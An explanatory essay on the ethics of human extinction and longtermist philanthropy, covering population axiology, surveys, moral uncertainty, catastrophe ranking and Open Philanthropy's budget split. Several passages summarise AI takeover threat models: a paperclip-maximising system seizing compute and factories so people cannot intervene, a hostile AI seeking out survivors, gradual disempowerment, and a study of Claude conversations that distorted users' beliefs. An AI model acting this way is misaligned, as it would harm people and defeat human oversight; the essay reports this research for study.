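Adding a neutral life can also offset a benefit to someone else. Suppose survival would raise one existing person from level 5 to 6 and add a second person at level 1. It would be better for both to live at 5, because the total would be higher and there would be no inequality. But having two people at 5 is not better than having one person at 5, since the extra life is neutral. So the outcome with levels 6 and 1 is not better than the original either, although the existing person gains and nobody loses. Someone who holds the asymmetry can therefore resist the charge of welcoming extinction, but may struggle to show that survival is better even when other values favour it.

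Views that give greater weight to suffering are harder to defend against the charge that they favour extinction. Negative utilitarians aim to minimise suffering and hold that happiness cannot outweigh it. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that they would have to approve of a weapon that killed everyone instantly and painlessly. Mogensen replies that killing only humans would leave animals to suffer, so the view at most favours ending all sentient life.

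### Culture, projects and successors

Someone can regret human extinction without counting the people who would never be born. Extinction would leave projects unfinished, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe or a lasting peace, and great art would decay with nobody to see it. Ord adds that humans may be the only beings in the universe who can act on a judgement of right and wrong.

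The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that part of valuing friendship, music or jokes is wanting them to last, and all of them would vanish with the human race. He also argues that people who knew extinction was near would become despondent and detached from much of what gives their lives value. A medical researcher, for example, might see little point in looking for a cure that nobody would live to use. This harm would fall on people who already exist, so a person-affecting view can count it. It would not arise if an AI system killed everyone without warning.

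The philosopher Johann Frick defends a conservative reason for survival, which is that humanity is valuable and people have reason to preserve valuable things that exist. Someone could want humanity to continue without wanting the largest possible population, just as a museum's curators want to keep its paintings safe without feeling obliged to fill the world with as many paintings as possible. Mogensen argues that conservatism supports survival less than its defenders have claimed. Someone who wants to conserve humanity may also reject a future of radically alien posthumans that a total utilitarian would welcome.

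These reasons support Parfit's claim that killing the last 1% of people would be worse than killing the same number while others survive. They give weaker support to his view of how much worse it would be. Losing all of Bach's music would be a great loss, but not a trillion times greater if a trillion times as many listeners would otherwise have been born. A donor persuaded by Scheffler or Frick has a reason to prioritize preventing extinction over preventing a disaster that humanity would survive, but no obvious way to use it to show that extinction is enormously worse.

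### Torres on extinction by superintelligence

Torres applies these disagreements to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Torres doubts that such a system is likely to kill everyone, but asks what would be bad about human extinction if it did. On "equivalence views", extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad. On "further-loss views", the state of being extinct is also bad. On "pro-extinctionist views", being extinct is better than continuing to exist, though most people who hold these views think mass killing is wrong.

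A catastrophe gets steadily worse as its death toll rises, but theorists disagree about what changes when the toll reaches 100%. Equivalence theorists think extinction adds nothing to the badness of the deaths, further-loss theorists think it makes the catastrophe much worse, and pro-extinctionists think it makes the catastrophe less bad. If a superintelligence instead used honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, an equivalence theorist would not object, but a total utilitarian would see an enormous tragedy.

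Torres holds a qualified equivalence view but still wants to prevent extinction. A violent end would kill more than eight billion people and cause unimaginable suffering. The victims might also feel a despair that other disasters do not cause, because nobody could console them with the thought that life would go on. But Torres sees the difference between extinction and near-extinction as one of degree. On this view, setting aside that extra despair, a war that kills 99% of people is about 99% as bad as one that kills everyone.

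A longtermist has several replies. Torres defends the plateau partly by arguing that humanity's absence would harm nobody, since nobody would be left to suffer from it. That inference relies on the person-affecting principle, which the non-identity problem casts doubt on. The longtermist can also point to losses other than unborn people's happiness, as Scheffler's and Frick's further-loss views do. Torres admits some sympathy with further-loss views, and so should perhaps give them weight when deciding what to do.

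Another of Torres's points is harder for longtermists to answer. On Bostrom's broad definition of humanity, a superintelligence that exterminated *Homo sapiens* would itself count as part of humanity. Two people can both say they want to prevent human extinction even if one would accept digital successors and the other would be horrified by them. Longtermists can say which successors they would accept, but doing so may reveal that they and their allies want different futures.

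In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) argues that Torres reviews too little literature, attributes views to whole movements from a few texts, and imagines superintelligence scenarios without evidence. He also objects to Torres's use of the label "digital eugenics" for a paper that Vilaça co-wrote about preserving human value in artificial successors if extinction were unavoidable. These criticisms weaken Torres's account of who believes what, but they do not affect the argument for the plateau.

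### What the public thinks

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about the two wars. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* by describing three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which gap was greater. The researchers classified those who chose the gap between 80% and 100% as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

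Other groups saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third reminded participants of the long-term consequences, and a fourth described a future without war, crime or sadness if humanity survived. Among participants who ranked the outcomes as expected, the table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

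| Version | Britain (1,251 people) | United States (855) | Oxford students (196) | People focused on existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and his colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term, and that more reflection might bring them closer to Parfit's view. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But most Americans still disagreed with Parfit after the researchers reminded them of the future, so neglect of the long term cannot be the whole explanation. The description of the wonderful future also mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture,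 which could have swayed people who don't care about adding happy lives. The existential-risk group was small, and some of its members came from an effective altruism newsletter, so their answers may reflect exposure to the argument.

In a separate American survey of 183 people, Schubert and colleagues found that 78% thought extinction would be bad. Asked whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better, participants averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Most of them evidently did not rely on the total view in judging extinction to be bad.

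Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found similar attitudes in later samples, with 69% of 185 Americans in 2022, 70% of 143 Chinese participants in 2023 and 66% of 251 Americans in 2024 saying that extinction within a century would be bad. They did not repeat the comparison with near-extinction, so these results replicate only the finding that most people think extinction is bad. The 2024 group ranked preventing extinction sixth among eight social priorities, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another experiment, with 568 Americans, a short course in expected value reasoning did not lead participants to give preventing extinction a higher priority.

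### When a theory you doubt decides the answer

Few people who study these theories are certain of any of them. One response is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, by multiplying the value each theory gives an option by one's credence in that theory (how likely one thinks it is to be true) and adding up the results. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that as the number of lives at stake grows, this method favours whatever the total and critical-level views recommend, even for someone who thinks those views are probably false.

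Take a donor who is 99% confident that only people alive today count and gives the total view the remaining 1%. At the prices Greaves and MacAskill assumed, $10 billion buys either 2.5 million lives saved by bed nets or one basis point less extinction risk. On the view the donor favours, the basis point is worth 800,000 lives, so nets are better. On the total view, with 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, it is worth a trillion. The weighted sum is

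0.99 × 800,000 + 0.01 × 1 trillion ≈ 10 billion lives,

which is 4,000 times the value of the nets. The donor's credence in the total view would have to fall below about one in 600,000 before nets won.

This calculation assumes that a life saved is worth the same amount on both theories, which neither theory can establish. If the donor instead rescales the theories so that the gap in value between the two options is the same on each, the 99% view prevails and the money goes to nets.

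A larger future population doesn't always strengthen the case for survival. If future people would live at level 5, each adds 5 units of value on the total view but subtracts 3 on a critical-level view with *α* at 8. A donor with 1% credence in the total view and 2% in the critical-level view would assign each future life a negative expected value, so a larger future would strengthen the case for extinction. Theories that give extra weight to suffering can have the same effect. For the calculation to support survival, a donor needs some confidence that future lives will be good enough to have positive value on more than one of these theories.

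Mogensen notes that some philosophers reject the whole approach because they think what someone ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, not on how confident that person is in each. A donor can also divide the budget among moral outlooks instead of adding up how each one ranks the options. A donor with 1% credence in the total view might then spend 1% of the money according to that view.

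## Why catastrophes short of extinction score lower

Parfit's second step, from a war that kills 99% of people to one that kills everyone, counts for so much because it prevents all future generations from existing. Most disasters would not do that. A donor who accepts the argument from the size of the future therefore has reason to rank survivable disasters mainly by the chance that humanity never recovers, rather than by how many people they kill.

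### The recoverability discount

Let *P* be the probability that a disaster happens, *D* the number of people it kills and *F* the number of people who would otherwise live later. Let *q* be the probability that the damage is permanent if the disaster does happen. If permanent collapse is as great a loss as extinction, the expected number of lives lost is

*P* × (*D* + *q* × *F*).

*q* is 1 for extinction and less than 1 for any other disaster, where the future counts for only that fraction of its full value. This reduction is called the recoverability discount.

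Shulman and Thornley report Ord's estimates of about 5% for full-scale nuclear war over a century and 0.1% for a nuclear existential catastrophe in the same period. These imply a chance *q* of roughly 2% that such a war, if it happened, would lead to existential catastrophe. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the expected loss would be 200 trillion of them, plus perhaps five billion deaths from the war. Those deaths would account for only about one part in 40,000 of the war's score.

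The discount also changes the order of the dangers. Ord estimates a 10% existential risk from AI, based on a 50% chance of human-level general AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it leads to existential catastrophe. On his figures, a full-scale nuclear war is half as likely as an existential catastrophe from AI, but after the discount it counts for only a hundredth as much.

The 5% is easier to check than the 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley's own estimate for full-scale war is around 3%, and they can point to close calls such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. There is no record of an industrial civilisation collapsing worldwide, so the evidence for *q* is much weaker.

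A slow recovery makes little difference over a billion-year future. If rebuilding took 10,000 years, humanity would lose at most a hundred-thousandth of that future, far less than the expected loss from a 2% chance of losing all of it.

### Two imaginary disasters

Suppose Disaster A has a 1% chance of happening and would kill everyone. Disaster B has a 50% chance of happening and would kill 10 million people, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing permanent collapse if it happens. These numbers are illustrative.

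With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the expected loss from A is 100 trillion lives (1% of 10¹⁶). The expected loss from B is 5 million lives from direct deaths, plus 50 billion from the small chance of permanent collapse (0.5 × 0.00001 × 10¹⁶). A therefore scores about 2,000 times as high as B, but it would score only about 16 times as high if only people now alive counted.

Nearly all of B's score comes from its tail, the unlikely branch in which nobody ever rebuilds, and the direct deaths make up only 0.01%. A programme that halved B's death toll without affecting the chance of collapse would therefore barely change the score. Halving the chance of collapse would cut the score almost in half, even if the programme prevented none of the direct deaths. The tail outweighs the deaths whenever *q* is greater than *D* ÷ *F*, which for B is one in a billion.

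The ranking of A above B is less secure than a ratio of 2,000 makes it seem. If B's chance of permanence were 2%, the figure Ord's estimates imply for nuclear war, the two disasters would tie. Nobody could tell by observation whether the true chance for a disaster like B was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000.

### Would the survivors rebuild?

A collapse could become permanent if the survivors died out. Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* examines this possibility. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) summarises her findings that catastrophes tend to leave some regions largely unaffected and that as few as 300 survivors might be able to restore the population.

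Scattered survivors are hard to wipe out. If 800,000 people survived in 80 separate groups, each with an independent 90% chance of dying out, the chance of all 80 dying out would be 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. The groups' fates would not be independent if a pathogen could spread from one to another, or if a hostile AI system kept running after the initial disaster and could look for survivors.

Rodriguez called the work a first step and said she was more confident in some parts than others. In a follow-up, she considered whether survivors might never regain modern technology and eventually die out. This could happen even if humanity were very likely to survive the first few decades.

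Survivors might also rebuild a worse civilisation than the one they lost. Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, gave this kind of lasting change as a major reason for Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophes, and treated extinction as one possible form of it. A year earlier, GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* had defined global catastrophic risks as those that could worsen humanity's very long-term trajectory, with no minimum death toll. Survivable disasters can therefore also score by leaving a worse civilisation, though the test is still the longtermist one of effects on the far future.

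### Decisive and accumulative risk

Scoring extinction and lesser catastrophes separately assumes that they are separate events with separate probabilities. Kasirzadeh (2024) doubts that AI harms can be divided this way. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, she distinguishes an abrupt path to existential catastrophe from a gradual one, in which smaller AI harms accumulate.

On the decisive path, a single superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster. In the standard thought experiment, someone gives the system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computing power because this helps with almost any goal, and the extra computing power makes it better at acquiring factories and energy supplies. Each gain also makes it harder for people to intervene. Ord had this sort of event in mind when he wrote that by catastrophe he meant "a single decisive event".

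On the accumulative path, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that weaken the institutions people rely on to cope with shocks. Eventually, a shock that a society with stronger institutions would have withstood causes a permanent collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, surveillance has taught people to censor themselves, and criminals can break into household devices. None of these harms is existential by itself, but then a cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and governments preoccupied with crises at home fail to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

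Kasirzadeh's evidence is that other complex systems fail in this way. The failure of one power station can bring down a grid, and a small trading error can set off a chain of automated sales. These cases make a cascade plausible but do little to show how likely a worldwide one is. She gives no probability and leaves open how to find the thresholds beyond which a society becomes fragile. She answers the objection that the model is too complicated to be useful by arguing that the complexity is real and calls for monitoring and simulations.

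A more important objection for the ranking is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending human history. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to be global, but it doesn't show that the survivors could never rebuild, and Rodriguez's findings suggest that they might rebuild. Kasirzadeh also allows a weaker reading, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe that isn't existential. The recoverability discount applies in full to such a catastrophe.

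### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a different way a catastrophe could become permanent. In their scenario, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, and with it the means to take control back. This could happen without society collapsing.

The argument starts from the fact that firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and films and political movements need human creators. That dependence gives ordinary people some influence even when nobody intends to serve them. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't. A government that draws its revenue from automated industry has less reason to listen to its citizens. AI systems produce more and more of the culture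 that shapes what people want, including their views about how much to hand over to AI. Losses of influence in one area then make it harder to resist losses in the others, even if no AI system plots a takeover.

The economic evidence is thin. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, notes that the argument's only chart, which shows wages collapsing as a share of income, follows a single scenario by the economists Korinek and Suh. That scenario limits how complex useful tasks can be, so machines eventually do all of them. In another of their scenarios, complexity has no limit and workers keep their share of income, at least initially.

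In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for loss of control on a smaller scale, in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of the four authors had also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper. The team rated each conversation for its potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or lead the user into actions that didn't fit their values. Some users sent romantic messages word for word as Claude had written them, and a few later regretted it. The most common severe problem, potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

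In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. A change in who was giving feedback might explain the rise. Users also approved of these cases more often than average, which suggests that market demand won't necessarily correct the problem.

But someone who relies too much on a chatbot can stop using it, whereas the people in Kulveit's scenario can't escape. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two are linked, because teams of people and AI systems might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output reflected human values less well. They didn't test whether this happens.

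### Who would still hold power?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that some would keep power. Some people would still own shares, land and data centres, and if AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from new copies might drive their pay down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax it. If developers had solved alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. On this view, the likely result is extreme inequality of power among humans.

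Defenders reply that legal ownership doesn't guarantee control. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. Property rights also depend on a state willing to enforce them. The example has a weakness, though, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution.

Replying to critics of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a co-author of the argument said the main empirical disagreement was whether collective action gets easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant and loyal AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a truce or invent new ways to commit their side to a threat. The co-author was unsure which would happen.

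A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment* could not construct a concrete story in which shareholders, dictators and corrupt politicians all lose out, and asked for one. A co-author agreed that the paper had not fully explained how gradual disempowerment relates to an AI takeover, and said that gradual disempowerment was interesting partly because it could make a takeover more likely.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit for describing feedback that makes things worse but almost none that counteracts this. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI in 2023. Jedlička expects such organised resistance to grow, and AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China. If he is right, a smooth, worldwide and permanent loss of control is less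 likely. But the resistance he describes could turn into violent conflict, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI-equipped security forces could suppress a revolt.

### Which lesser harms move up

Longtermists can accept both arguments and still rank harms by the same measure. According to both, *q* is higher for some AI harms than it seems. Mass unemployment, automated propaganda, surveillance and dependence on AI in government score higher if they contribute to an irreversible loss.

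An outcome can score high even on a sceptic's estimate of its probability. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If those outcomes had a 10% chance, total disempowerment would have a 1% chance, the same as Disaster A and ten times Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from nuclear war. Extreme concentration of power, with a small group holding power permanently, could also be an existential catastrophe.

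The essay's case for giving this work lower priority depends more on timing. A coup or an AI takeover may leave no time to respond, but people could study a gradual loss of control as it happened, with help from better AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns, however, that the changes may be too subtle to detect before people have ceded their authority. It also calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, because nobody can tell whether a grant has reduced it without one.

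With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, lowering the chance of permanent collapse by one in a billion is worth 10 million lives. An advocate for almost any cause could argue that their work achieves a reduction that small, so a donor needs some reason to think that one harm raises the chance of collapse more than another. Kasirzadeh proposes that regulators monitor particular sectors and share data, much as financial regulators track risks to the banking system. This monitoring might eventually supply such reasons.

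These harms move up the ranking only because they could cause something worse, as Maxipok implies. A programme that restored people's trust in what they hear over the phone might therefore score much higher than one that repaid every victim of voice cloning.

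## How donors' moral views became budgets

Open Philanthropy never followed Maxipok strictly. In 2018 Karnofsky set out a plan to divide Tuna and Moskovitz's money among rival moral outlooks. He expected to recommend at least half of it for longtermist work, although longtermism conflicted with his own moral intuitions.

### A low threshold

Karnofsky defined a "long-termist" by a moral claim and a methodological one. The moral claim is that creating a happy person is worth at least 1% as much as giving a happy life to someone who would otherwise have had a poor one. The methodological claim is that donors can reasonably act on the belief that good philanthropy may affect the eventual size and happiness of civilisation, and that this effect outweighs all of philanthropy's earlier effects.

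The 1% threshold is very low given the size of the future. If 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, counting each at 1% of a present person gives the equivalent of 10¹⁴ lives, or 12,500 times the present population. Someone could therefore value future people far less than the total view does and still qualify as a long-termist. Karnofsky noted that people could also become long-termists without the moral claim, for example by trying to prevent a vast future full of suffering, but he considered this a much narrower target than reducing the risk of extinction.

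He suggested two versions of the alternative, near-termism. One counts only the good that somebody could in principle observe within about fifty years. The other also counts future generations, but only up to 10 to 100 times the number of people now alive. The second version can favour AI safety. At Greaves and MacAskill's price, cutting extinction risk by a basis point does more good than spending the same money on bed nets if more than 25 billion lives are at stake, and even the lower cap allows about 80 billion.

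Karnofsky's intuition was that improving the lives of people who will exist anyway matters far more than adding happy people, but he had come across good arguments against this view. He put the chance at "easily over 10%" that he would eventually change his mind and value preventing extinction at least a trillion times more than he would by counting only present lives. He gave similar odds that civilisation, if it survived the next few hundred years, would become enormous, overwhelmingly good and much harder to destroy.

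### Why one scale would give longtermism everything

If a funder spends a fixed sum by scoring every grant on one scale and funding the highest scorers, grants with the largest stakes score highest even at low credence. With Karnofsky's 10% chance of a trillionfold difference, this method would have given longtermism the whole budget.

Karnofsky doubted that a single scale was legitimate, because the choice of unit can decide the result. In his example, a donor gives 10% credence to the view that a chicken's interests count for 1% of a person's, and 90% to the view that they count for nothing. If the unit is a human life, a chicken is worth 0.1% of a person in expectation. That is enough to direct most near-term money to helping chickens, since Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns could spare more than 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If the unit is a chicken's life, the same credences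 strongly favor people, because a person is worth 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other. Karnofsky found the first calculation more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing it, and he thought comparing present and future people raised the same difficulty.

He also thought that using the single scale begged the question. Many near-termists distrust calculations that depend on speculation about the distant future. A donor who treats that distrust as one more probability in such a calculation has already assumed that the calculation is the right way to settle the matter.

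Another of Karnofsky's examples concerned what he called outlier opportunities. If cage-free campaigns improve 1,000 chicken-years of life per dollar, GiveWell's top charities improve one human year for $500, and a chicken-year is worth 0.5% of a human year, then the campaigns do 2,500 times as much good per dollar. A treatment for a rare disease that improved two million human years for $1 million would be 1,000 times as good as the usual health grant but less than half as good as the campaigns, so a donor who compared everything on one scale would turn it down. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it. He considered the principle even more relevant to longtermism, under which a donor would pass over almost any opportunity to help people now, however extraordinary.

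### How the buckets got their sizes

His solution was to split the capital into buckets for different worldviews, each with its own standard. The main ones were long-termist, near-termist with animals included, and near-termist for humans only. A long-termist grant would have to be a better use of money than the last dollar that would otherwise be spent from the long-termist bucket, and would never compete directly with funding for bed nets.

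The simplest rule is to give each bucket a share of the money equal to the donor's credence in its worldview. Karnofsky wanted to adjust those shares for how much was at stake. If a donor has 80% credence in one worldview and 20% in another, but the second offers opportunities 1,000 times as good if it is correct, the second would get 20% of the money under a split by credence and all of it if every opportunity were compared on a single scale. Karnofsky planned to choose a share between those two.

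A further adjustment came from "fairness agreements", which treat the worldviews as people who share a fortune before they know anything about the dangers of the coming century. The long-termist might offer to take less money if the risk of permanent collapse turned out to be low, in return for more if it turned out to be high. The near-termist could also gain from this deal, so Open Philanthropy could honour it as if the two had agreed to it.

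Karnofsky's beliefs about AI affected the budget through these agreements. If transformative AI might arrive soon, the present was an unusually good time to influence the long-run future, and few other philanthropists were trying. The long-termist bucket could therefore receive more than its original share. Because this forecast about AI helped enlarge the long-termist budget, it is hard to say how much of the "at least 50%" was due to ethics. Karnofsky gave no formula for the figure. He wanted staff to enter their own numbers and argue about the differences, and he left the final decision to the funders of Good Ventures.

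He also set aside about 10% for "straightforward charity", meaning gifts that plainly help people and don't depend on exotic claims. He said he would trust a funder's motives more if it made such gifts even when they left significantly less money for its other aims. Other members of Open Philanthropy's board, including Tuna and Moskovitz, mostly supported the reserve because they would worry more about deceiving themselves without it. The reserve was the starting point for a $75 million allocation to GiveWell's top charities for 2017.

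### The train to crazy town

Cotra, who worked on the allocation, described the worldviews to 80,000 Hours in 2021. She said the longtermist camp accepts the total view and follows it to the conclusion that protecting the chance to settle space matters more than almost anything else.

The near-termists Cotra describes accept that future people matter. They helped pay for Target Malaria, an attempt to eradicate the disease, partly because it would protect children not yet born. But they resist a line of philosophy that ends with existential risk as the only thing that counts. Cotra compared the argument to a "train going to crazy town", which longtermists stay on and near-termists get off before it reaches that conclusion.

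Following longtermist reasoning further leads to stranger arguments. In one thought experiment, God flips a coin and creates either ten people or ten billion, each in a numbered box. You find that your box is number three. That seems to be strong evidence that there are only ten boxes, since you would probably have seen a much higher number otherwise. By the same reasoning, people who find themselves very early in human history should suspect that it will be short. Philosophers dispute the inference, but if it holds, extinction is both more likely and harder to prevent than it appears. Cotra had once been more willing to let the size of the future outweigh everything else, but arguments like this made her more sympathetic to people who had stopped short of that view.

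Cotra found fairness agreements between worldviews awkward because the result depends on how little the parties are assumed to know when they make the deal. Before anyone knew the size of the universe, a longtermist would have traded away influence in small universes to get more in large ones. The universe could always have had more stars than ours does, so a longtermist bargaining at the beginning of time would have given up nearly all the money in our world. She suggested allocating perhaps a quarter of the capital by fairness agreements, and basing most of that on more modest starting points, such as what staff at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had expected around 2010.

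Cotra didn't think diminishing returns could justify the split either. They explain why the longtermist bucket pays for work on pandemics as well as AI. But a longtermist who thinks the future is 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present would rather save a spare dollar than spend it on malaria. Open Philanthropy funds malaria work because it refused to let one worldview decide everything. Cotra doubted that her most and least longtermist colleagues would differ by more than about a factor of two in the share they gave it.

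By then staff had begun to take a less theoretical approach, thinking in terms of 10 or 20 smaller buckets instead of the three large ones. For each, they asked how quickly they would learn whether it was working and how easily they might be fooling themselves. Cotra gave two examples, both longtermist. Better vaccine manufacturing did well on these questions, and paying untested people to retrain as AI safety researchers did worse.

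### Berger's case for the other half

Berger then ran Open Philanthropy's giving to global health, farm animals and scientific research. In 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, also from 2021, he accepted that most ethical value probably lies in the far future. He was much less sure that this should guide anyone's decisions, and he thought he and his longtermist colleagues disagreed more about how to reason under uncertainty than about values.

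Berger borrowed an example from Carl Shulman. Someone who saved a neighbour's life 10,000 years ago may have done the most good by making everything afterward happen a millionth of a year sooner, so that perhaps a hundred more people are alive today. The rescuer could not have foreseen this. Berger admitted that this ignorance, which philosophers call cluelessness, also undermines near-term giving, since bed nets have distant effects that nobody can predict. Cluelessness is therefore a reason to hedge, but not by itself a reason to prefer bed nets.

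Berger's argument from feedback favours near-term work. When campaigns against cages for hens started to win, donors could see the results, and funding for the campaigns grew more than tenfold. A biosecurity funder can find out whether laboratories are using a new method of detecting pathogens, but can't observe whether the risk of extinction has fallen. Within AI safety, the desire for feedback made Berger more enthusiastic about practical research on existing systems. He also remarked that a grant to train a language model not to swear is far removed from the philosophical case, which concerns the fate of the universe.

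Berger also worried that longtermist work might do harm. He cited the physicist Michael Nielsen's suggestion that effective altruists' warnings about AI had sped up the technology by helping to bring about DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger said he hadn't seen the movement confront this possibility, though he did not say Nielsen was right. His other example was Carl Sagan's objection to asteroid deflection. Sagan argued that large impacts are so rare that people would be more likely to use the technology to threaten one another than to save the planet.

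Berger was still glad the longtermist programme existed. He expected the money to be split about 50/50, though he thought either side could get anywhere from 30% to 70%. But in 2021 the longtermist team spent well under its budget because it couldn't find enough grants it believed in.

### What the donors themselves believe

Karnofsky, Cotra and Berger were advisers. The 2018 plan records that Tuna and Moskovitz shared the intuition behind straightforward charity, and Cotra mentioned that they aimed to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. Neither fact shows whether they think the absence of happy people is a loss. They could approve a divided budget while holding almost any of the views represented in it, or while as unsure as Karnofsky was.

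There is less evidence of Tallinn's moral views. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's mission is consistent with longtermism, but also with wanting to preserve humanity for Frick's reasons. The Long-Term Future Fund's remit describes how its managers were supposed to use the money, but it doesn't show why each donor gave it.

The FTX Future Fund is the clearest case, because Beckstead, who led it in 2022, had made the argument as a philosopher before he spent money on it. He finished his dissertation in 2013. The following year Open Philanthropy reported that he was working at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford, while investigating possible global catastrophic risks for Open Philanthropy on contract. He was due to join its staff in December. But Open Philanthropy's leading candidates among catastrophic risks in 2014 were biosecurity and geoengineering, the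 deliberate alteration of the climate. AI was on a list of possible causes that still needed investigation.

### Did longtermism put AI first?

Longtermism alone does not seem to have persuaded Karnofsky to prioritise AI, since he encountered the argument years before he did so. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls meeting people in 2007 who warned him about advanced AI and pointed him to Bostrom's argument for reducing existential risk. He thought the subject deserved more attention than it was getting but stayed sceptical for years. Most of the people he met who supported MIRI, a research group that worked on AI risk, told him its goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success made it the best charity. He rejected that argument, as did MIRI itself.

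Between 2012 and 2015, Karnofsky mainly changed his view of the evidence. He had assumed that computer scientists knew of strong objections to these warnings and simply weren't bothering to state them. Then Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He had also hoped that developers would build transparent "tools" instead of agents that pursue their own goals, and the success of deep learning made that seem less likely. None of these changes required a new opinion about the value of future people.

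Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His forecast that it might arrive within twenty years was central to the decision. If he had thought the chance negligible, he would still have worked on AI, but with less urgency.

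In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published that year, Karnofsky made his case using the foundation's normal tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability. He ranked deliberate misuse and accidents with powerful systems above unemployment and inequality. He thought that unemployment and inequality would probably do less extreme damage and develop gradually enough for people to respond, and that they already received more attention. Someone who cared only about people now alive could accept all of these reasons. They justify putting catastrophes above job losses, but they don't establish that extinction is far worse than a catastrophe humanity would survive.

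The long-termist bucket came two years later, and the grants partly shaped the philosophy behind it. Karnofsky said in 2018 that he took longtermism more seriously partly because he had found important and neglected work for longtermists to do, mostly on catastrophic risks. He added that a large enough reduction in those risks could be worth paying for even if it were only for the present generation's sake.

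Cotra also stressed the forecast when she spoke to 80,000 Hours, calling it an important part of the case for focusing on AI. When Open Philanthropy was planning to expand its giving in 2018 and early 2019, the likely date of transformative AI became about the most urgent factual question for the budget. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a convinced longtermist choosing between AI and pandemics would also want to know the date.

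Longtermism's influence is clearer in the size of the budget. Near-termist arguments might have justified a substantial AI programme, but the 2018 plan reserved at least half the capital for work to improve the odds of a good long-term future. Part of that share reflected the enormous stakes longtermists see in the far future, which near-termists would not have counted.

Longtermism also influenced which catastrophes took priority. Berger told 80,000 Hours that the biosecurity team cared most about pandemics 10 or 100 times worse than COVID-19, and gave lower priority to measures that would help only against another COVID. He thought this was correct for a team focused on humanity's long-term future. He also pointed out that the more that ordinary pandemic preparedness also protects against the worst cases, the more crowded that work becomes, which pushes longtermists towards measures that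 help only in those cases. Donors who count only present lives might also worry about extreme pandemics, but they would have less reason to leave COVID-sized ones to others.

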